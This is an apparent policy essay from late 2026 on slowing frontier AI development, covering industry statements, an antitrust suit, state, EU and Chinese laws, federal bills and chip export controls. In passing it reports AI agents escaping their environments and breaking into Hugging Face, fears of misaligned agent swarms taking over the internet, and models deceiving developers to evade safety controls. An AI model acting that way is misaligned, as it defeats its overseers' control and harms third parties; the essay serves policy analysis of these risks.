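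*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter whose signatories wanted the option to slow down to exist in case the world needed it, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted the companies to start designing mechanisms for coordination before the government got involved.

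The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the main criticisms: regulatory capture, virtue signalling, naivety about China, and the oddity of an industry asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself. The last criticism fails to account for the signatories' point about the disadvantage of stopping alone. But the companies could still have worked out a measure or a trigger in the meantime.

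### What the leaders said in September

The danger soon seemed more concrete, because OpenAI's agents had escaped their intended environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development in response, but on 3 September it still released GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

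*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he believed an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Under his proposal, companies could continue training models but would take adequate time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

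His plan had three steps. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did. Frontier developers in democratic countries would together set safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law prevented this. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

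Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier", as Brewster reported in *'Dario is right'* (2026), and promised to bring in evaluators too. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Altman expected progress to stay rapid but thought it should be slower than it could be, because safety cases and monitoring were worth slowing down for. He welcomed federal safety standards but, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), saw no need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, had written days earlier that the company would work with other developers with or without government support.

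Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), wrote only "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, also agreed that the pace should be slower, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). The four men had not agreed on how much to slow down.

### The opposition

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the July letter. Zuckerberg had told Axios that he worried more about centralization than about the specific risks other people discussed, and that it would be far more dangerous if only some people, businesses or countries had the most powerful AI. This is a serious objection to a pact between a few companies, because they would control both the technology and the timetable. It is a weaker objection to a limit that a government sets publicly.

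The Trump administration objected mainly because of China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. After Amodei's essay, Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also points to an economic motive, since about 40% of the stock market depended on expectations about AI.

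Bessent's argument is a good objection to a long halt, but a country that slows down for less time than its lead stays ahead. Amodei argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. Bessent also predicted China's choice while announcing America's, the self-fulfilling pattern Carlsmith warned about.

Other critics thought the companies were offering too little. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted them to pause development. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, and that technology companies often pay lobbyists to oppose policies their leaders publicly support. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic leads rivals to copy its safety practices, but argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that it also leads them to race towards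 superintelligence, and that its practices are still far from adequate.

### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may decide on its own to improve its products more slowly, but an agreement with its rivals that they will all do so can be illegal.

Amodei had anticipated the problem. He wrote that it would help if the government mediated or at least enabled talks between the companies, and that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. On 18 September, six days after his essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages, and their evidence is almost entirely public. They treat Amodei's essay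 as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They also cite Lehane's confirmation on 15 September that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs argue that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable and that companies should compete on responsibility instead of agreeing to collective restraint. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. An American court might be sympathetic to them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger.

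The companies can reply that they never agreed on how much to slow down. This may help their legal defense, but only because the slowdown was so loosely defined. A pact that set a measure, a limit and a schedule of inspections would be more useful but also much easier to prove in court.

The lawsuit also makes it riskier to send the public signals that a stag hunt requires. The plaintiffs cite the leaders' announcements as evidence of a conspiracy and Amodei's question about a waiver as evidence that he knew the risk. A cautious lawyer would now advise an AI company to say less about its willingness to slow down.

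Competitors have more freedom to act together when they deal with the government. American courts generally protect companies that jointly ask for a law, and the plaintiffs don't object to such requests, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

### What the companies had done by December

OpenAI paused training again in late September because its agents had escaped another secure environment, not as part of a pact. Altman also postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until the company could make "confident safety decisions".

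The White House accord of 29 September came closest to a joint agreement, but it did not commit the companies to slow down. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page text, which Trump called "morally binding". Leaving out a slowdown probably made it easier for Meta to sign. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The same day, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant.

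Anthropic went further on 30 November. Besides holding back releases, it delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's prices prove little, but investors evidently did not panic about a company slowing down alone.

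An advantage of a fixed wait is that it slows fast development more than slow development. Suppose a company needs a certain number of working days to turn one model into the next, and stops all of this work during the wait. The table shows the resulting speed as a share of the speed without a wait.

| Working days per model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 93% | 75% | 67% |
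| 90 | 87% | 60% | 50% |
| 30 | 68% | 33% | 25% |
| 7 | 33% | 10% | 7% |

If automation cut the work of building a model from 90 days to seven, a company could build about 52 models a year with no wait, but fewer than four with a 90-day wait. The wait therefore limits the pace of development even if nobody can measure how much AI is accelerating research.

These figures are upper limits on the effect, because staff can keep working with the previous model during the wait, and a company may need two weeks for safety tests anyway. Someone also has to decide what counts as helping with the next model, since a model that repairs a company's general software may still save its researchers time.

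At 14 days per generation, Anthropic would need about 26 generations to gain one of the extra years Amodei hoped for, and at 90 days it would need about four. The six-week delay gains roughly a ninth of a year. Anthropic's measures are a useful trial of the method but too small to provide the time Amodei said was necessary.

Measured against what a joint slowdown needs, the companies had made most progress on checks:

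| Need | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shared measure of pace | None announced, although OpenAI wants common measures of progress towards self-improving AI |
| Trigger | None in common; OpenAI paused after its own accidents |
| Limit | Anthropic's 14-day wait and training delay, which bind only Anthropic |
| Mutual checks | Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, but no joint limit for them to check |
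| Way to restart | Only in Anthropic's own measures |
| Legal cover | No waiver announced, and a lawsuit against four companies |

### Companies outside the pact

A pact that left out Meta and the Chinese developers could gain only as much time as its members' lead over the nearest outsider. Suppose that outsider is six months behind and keeps working at full speed. If the members halve their pace, the outsider catches up in a year, during which the members make six months' progress. If they slow to three-quarters of their pace, it catches up in two years, and they make 18 months' progress. Either way, the members reach that level six months later than they would have at full speed.

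A pact can still help, because its members no longer have to worry about each other. If two companies are a month apart and the nearest outsider is six months behind them, the leader alone can delay by only one month before the other catches up, but together they can delay by six. To delay by a year or two, the pact would have to include every developer within that distance of the frontier, or something else would have to slow the outsiders. Followers that copy the leaders' methods would also slow down somewhat, but nobody knows by how much.

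### Protecting the incumbents

The leading companies might also use a joint slowdown to protect their position. When Amodei proposed in June that the government be able to block dangerous AI, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Companies that agree to release new models less often can spend less on development and keep charging for old ones.

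Whether a limit protects incumbents depends largely on whom it burdens. A delay that applies only to the most capable models gives smaller rivals a chance to catch up at the leaders' expense. Requiring expensive audits of every developer favors incumbents, since a large company can afford them more easily than a new one. Companies making an honest safety pact would have no reason to include prices or customers in it, and an outside body could set the pact's limits and decide when they end.

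In November Amodei proposed putting the speed limit and the pacing of frontier development into federal law. A legal limit would bind Meta as well as the companies that favour slowing down, and none of them would need a private agreement that could be challenged as a cartel.

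## National and state laws

A law can bind companies that would never join a voluntary pact. It can also penalize companies that don't follow a safety practice and give officials information that companies might otherwise withhold. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but argued that only legislation could make every company accept them.

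Laws on AI safety come in three strengths:

- **Disclosure:** a developer has to tell officials or the public how it handles risks. This can embarrass a careless company, but one that openly admits to a serious danger may carry on.
- **Mandatory audit or evaluation:** someone has to check the company's reports or test its models. An audit may show only that a company follows its own policy, however weak the policy is.
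- **Power to block:** an official can stop a developer from releasing a model, or from training it, whether or not the developer agrees.

On 16 September 2026, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen told US Senate leaders in a letter that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. The coalition wanted the government to set those standards and to make independent audits compulsory, because companies can limit what voluntary audits cover.

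A strict rule can be weak in practice if the regulator has too few staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on one blueprint for federal rules, points out that mandatory testing constrains companies only as far as the testing agency can keep up with new models. If models may go ahead by default when the agency runs out of time, an overworked agency will let dangerous models through. If models must wait until testing is finished, the agency will delay safe ones, and companies will press for weaker rules.

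### American state laws

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, is the first American law on frontier AI safety. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (single arithmetic operations), but its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

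These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. Every three months, they must report to the state's emergency office on the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

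California's attorney general enforces SB 53 and can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). An analysis by the California Legislature shows that an earlier draft set the limit at $10 million. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A fine of that size may persuade it to publish a report on time, but not to give up months of sales.

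SB 53 also lets developers write their own frameworks. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. So in February 2026, a month after the law took effect, it didn't prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

The definition of an incident leaves another gap, because loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A computer break-in like the one at Hugging Face would not qualify on that ground. It might still qualify if the model had deceived its developer to get around safety controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

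New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. Developers will have to register with the state, publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The final law omits an earlier version's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

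Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, takes effect on the same day. It imposes similar disclosure duties and, from 2028, requires large developers to undergo an annual independent audit, the first such requirement in any state. None of the three laws lets officials stop a developer that reports honestly and follows its own framework.

### The European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on sale by then. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass this threshold, so the notice may be due before training ends. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks,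 protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. Signatories give the Commission a safety framework and a report on each model, and they generally have to bring in outside evaluators. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, and xAI signed its safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but must still meet the Act's duties in some other way.

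Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue. The Commission can also test a model itself and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. These powers cover models on sale in the EU, so they don't apply to a developer that trains a model in another country and uses it only for its own research there.

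Fixed thresholds also become less useful over time. If the compute needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, by July 2027 developers will need only 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for what took 10²⁶ when SB 53 came into force. A model trained with that amount would be covered by the European law but not the California one. The Commission can change its threshold, much as members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten their limits, but California's technology department can only recommend changes to the state legislature.

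China requires security assessments before some AI services are released, but these largely check for illegal and politically unacceptable content. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Services that could influence public opinion need an assessment and have to register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Officials can order a provider to correct violations or suspend its service. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the worst breaches. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

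The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop AI without offering it to the public. The Measures therefore wouldn't apply to a laboratory that trained a far more capable model and used it to build the next, as long as it kept them from the public. The Chinese government could surely stop such a project, but it would be using its general power over companies rather than the Measures. China's regulator has shown that it can act quickly against many products at once. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign, it reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products that broke its rules.

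Enforcement of the Western laws has barely begun. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without the safeguards its framework called for. OpenAI denied the accusation. Neither California nor the European Commission is known to have fined a frontier developer under these rules. New York and Illinois can't do so until their laws take effect.

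### Control without a statute

The US government already influences which models reach the public, though Congress has not given it the power to block them. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary review that lasts up to 30 days and gives officials no authority to approve or stop a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). But AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that later that month OpenAI restricted a new model at the administration's request. Hours afterwards, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model.

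By July the Trump administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, according to two people quoted in a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that it approved releases. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finished a testing framework in August but had not published it a month later. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and notes that outsiders can't tell which models it covers.

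This arrangement took weeks to set up, whereas a statute would have taken months or years. But it works only while companies want the government's goodwill and the government cares about safety. A company that disagrees with a decision has no published standard to appeal to, and the public can't check whether officials treat rivals equally. The White House accord has the same weakness. It is still nonbinding, even though its task force and company leaders set an end-of-month deadline on 3 December for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

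### The federal bills

Congress began with a much broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. Two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated the draft of nearly 300 pages in June 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal framework for frontier AI so far but harmful on balance, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

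On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier AI as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. Under the bill, a new Commerce Department official would license private "independent verification organisations" to check the developers. In *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), Rep. Trahan's office says that a loss of control would count as a critical incident even if nobody was hurt, which would close the gap in California's definition. The government could suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

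Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. It is now one of three proposals that Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what a developer has to do before it may proceed:

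- **The revised FRONTIER Act** relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require a licence before a developer releases an advanced model. It also relies on independent verification organisations.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any use, including internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

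The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that deals directly with the pace of development. It would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, to limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or the resources it puts into building new models. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs such as compute would be easier to check than one on capabilities, as it would be in a pact between companies.

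SAFE's weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other measures would start 18 months later. If it became law in March 2027, the routine tests and limits would begin in September 2028. Until then, the secretary could stop projects but would lack the inspections meant to identify which ones to stop.

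None of these proposals is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September. That month senators were also negotiating a draft bill that would allow the federal government to block unsafe models, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) noted that it would override state laws. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help, but their bills would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

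### What could stop a training run

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Coverage | Strength | Could it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Disclosure | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Disclosure | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Starts January 2027, audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Disclosure, then audit | No |
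| EU AI Act | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Models on sale in the EU, with the strictest duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Evaluation, and power to block sale | No |
| China's Interim Measures | In force since 2023 | Services for the public in mainland China | Evaluation, and power to suspend a service | No |
| White House review | Operating | Developers that cooperate | Voluntary evaluation, with informal control of releases | No |
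| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed | Frontier developers | Audit, and power to block | Possibly |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced | Advanced models | Evaluation, and licence before release | Not through the licence |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier developers | Evaluation, power to block, and limits on growth | Yes |

No law in the table currently gives officials clear power to stop a dangerous training run. The strongest rules in force apply when a model goes on sale, which is too late if the danger comes from a model that the developer uses internally or loses control of during training. Requiring a licence for release has the same problem unless the regulator can also inspect models still in development.

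### Would a licence only handicap the country that adopts it?

Carlsmith is more optimistic about domestic regulation than about international restraint, though he is fairly pessimistic about both. He argues that solving coordination problems between private actors is a basic function of a state. A government can impose the same limit on all competing companies and punish any that break it.

In the example of a company deciding whether to hold back a model for three months, the company lost 15 units if it waited alone and gained 1 if everyone waited. Suppose it gains 12 by releasing while the others wait, because it takes their customers, and that nobody gains or loses if they all release. Without a law, each company does better to release whatever the others do, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. An expected penalty above 11 for releasing makes waiting the better choice if the others wait,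 and one above 15 makes it the better choice whatever they do. If officials catch only half of violators, the penalty itself has to exceed 30 to bring the expected penalty above 15.

A fine of $1 million is far too small to do this for a large AI company. Licensing could work better, because a company can't openly sell a model without a licence and so can't collect the 12 units.

Opponents reply, as Bessent did about a pause, that a licence slows the country's own developers while foreign ones continue. The size of this handicap depends on whether the law regulates sales or training. The EU's duties apply to anyone who sells a model in Europe, so a Chinese or American company faces the same rules there as Mistral. A rule about sales therefore disadvantages domestic companies mainly in foreign markets. A rule about training, the kind that would reach the most dangerous models, does apply only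 to developers within the country's jurisdiction.

Even then, the handicap is small while the country is ahead. Like a pact between companies, a common rule lets the country use its lead over foreign rivals for safety, rather than have its companies use it up racing each other. The rule could tighten or loosen as the lead changes. A law is also a stronger signal to a rival government than a speech, because undoing it takes another vote, so it may make a joint slowdown between countries more likely.

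The objection is much stronger once the country has lost its lead. If a foreign developer has caught up and does not intend to slow down, stricter rules at home can no longer prevent the catastrophe, though they may still keep the country from adding to the risk. A race can also continue within the country if licensing exempts the government's own projects. The EU AI Act, for example, excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A licensing law would have to cover government projects too, or a separate authority would have to hold them to the same standard.

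Domestic licensing can therefore stop a race between companies in one country, but only for about as long as that country stays ahead of others. To slow a foreign developer that doesn't sell its models in that country, the government needs control over something the developer has to buy.

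## Controls on AI chips and computing power

Every frontier developer needs AI chips, so a government that controls the supply of chips can affect developers its laws don't reach. Chips are easier to control than algorithms and trained models, which are files that people can copy and send abroad in minutes. A chip has to be made in a factory, can be in only one place at a time and needs electricity. According to Carlsmith, AI's dependence on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain is a significant source of leverage for capability restraint.

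Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, notes that a Bangkok company in the case reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Those servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

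So far the United States has used its control over chips to hold China back, not to slow AI in general. Its export controls don't limit how fast American developers can go. The controls can still help a pivotal process by lengthening those developers' lead, giving them more time they could use for safety work. The tools for tracking chips could also support an agreement that both countries join.

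### From lithography machines to data centres

A lithography machine uses light to print circuits onto silicon wafers. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells them. Nvidia and other designers send their plans to a manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the processors. A packaging plant then joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply it with data quickly enough to keep it busy. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that this memory is itself in short supply. Finally, server makers build the chips into machines for data centres. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, American cloud companies hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. (An H100-equivalent is as much computing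 power as one H100, an Nvidia chip from that year.)

| Stage | Main suppliers | Rough share | China's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | All sales | Older machines, which make advanced chips at higher cost |
| Chip design | Nvidia, then Google, Amazon and AMD | Nvidia has over half | Huawei, Cambricon |
| Advanced manufacture | TSMC | About 90% | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all | Domestic memory, some years behind |
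| Data centres | American cloud companies | About 80% of advanced AI compute | Its own data centres, or renting abroad |

Controls at different stages work at different speeds. Refusing to sell a lithography machine reduces the supply of chips for years but doesn't affect chips already in use. A ban on chip sales works within months. A cloud company can cut off a customer the same day, but only if it knows who the customer is.

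The first four stages depend on companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea as well as the United States. American export law applies to many of the foreign companies because it covers foreign chips made with American technology.

### Export policy since 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia responded with a weaker chip, the H20, that stayed within the limits. The Trump administration restricted the H20 too in April 2025. It relented in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

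In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controlled exports of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25% of the proceeds. Under a January 2026 rule described in Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, now considers each licence application for such sales on its merits instead of presuming it will refuse. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, exporters must show that the processing power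 they send won't exceed half of what they ship to American customers. They must also list any remote users in China and certain other countries.

Few of these chips reached China. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered the mainland by November 2026. That month Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China even though the US government allowed the sales, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported.

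### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Far more chips reached China illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines two estimates. One starts with the nearly 300,000 that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, allows for false allegations and failed shipments, and scales up for smuggling that nobody detected. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by how much each sells. Their medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are reasonably close. But Epoch thinks the share of smuggling that is detected could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, and improving the estimate would require better evidence on that share.

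*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) finds other signs in trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where goods were made, whereas Taiwan records where it ships them, so the difference consists of servers that passed through other countries. Some are ordinary servers that anyone may export, but those arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they are AI servers. Nanos and colleagues estimate the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. An H100 and its share of the cooling use about 1.4 kilowatts, so that would be over a million H100s, which is above Epoch's median but within its range.

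Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Alibaba and others. Such rentals were generally legal. Nvidia's auditors initially found only about 86,000 of the chips, though Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

Nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The main thing this wide range shows is the need for reporting. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

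The controls' effect on China's chip supply is easier to see than their effect on its AI models. Epoch's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had legally bought or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and that it had about 1.9 million including smuggled chips, or roughly 9% of the world's total. Without controls, Chinese companies would surely have bought more. Smuggling increased the stock by about 55%. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, that increase is equivalent to about five months of progress.

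Yet Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier. They can learn from published methods, build on open-weight models and train on American models' answers. They also don't need as much compute as all American companies combined. According to Epoch AI, the smuggled chips alone provided about as much compute as xAI had at the time.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed part of the rental loophole on 19 November. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that provides Chinese companies with a "significant volume" of computing power. Data centres that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of shops and social media companies. It also requires licences for exports to Indonesia,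 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer is American. It formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of about 15,800. So the threshold equals about 760 H100s, in one data centre or several linked ones.

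The rule seems to have had an effect before BIS enforced it. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and Nanos and colleagues report that banks have paused loans for related projects. But they note that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would bring remote use under export law. According to *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), the act has passed the House but not the Senate.

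### Keeping track of chips and their users

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is, and owners would have to report any sale or move. No government is known to run one. Exporters have to report some shipments, and manufacturers know who first buys each chip, but a chip can change hands several times after that.

With a registry, inspectors could check a random sample instead of counting every chip. If the registry had listed Megaspeed's 136,000 chips and 50,000 of them really were missing, an inspector who asked to see ten chips at random would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.63¹⁰). If only 1% were missing, the inspector would need to check about 300 for a 95% chance.

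Some cloud companies must check who their customers are. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that Chinese buyers of H200s must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The November rule requires data centres elsewhere to find out who ultimately owns their customers. Under a private requirement Nvidia added on 30 November, smaller cloud companies will have to use a tool to verify the identity and location of the people using its chips, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). None of these measures requires cloud companies everywhere to report large training runs regularly, whoever the customer is.

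A location check could reveal when someone has moved a chip to China. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge, and the chip replies using a secret key stored in its hardware. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. That rules out mainland China, which is about 2,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip look further away, but can't make it look closer. The method fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in another device. It also can't show who is using the chip or for what.

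The Chip Security Act, which Congress may add to its annual defence bill this month, would require some form of checking. Representative Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, claims that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do it, but the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, calls the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

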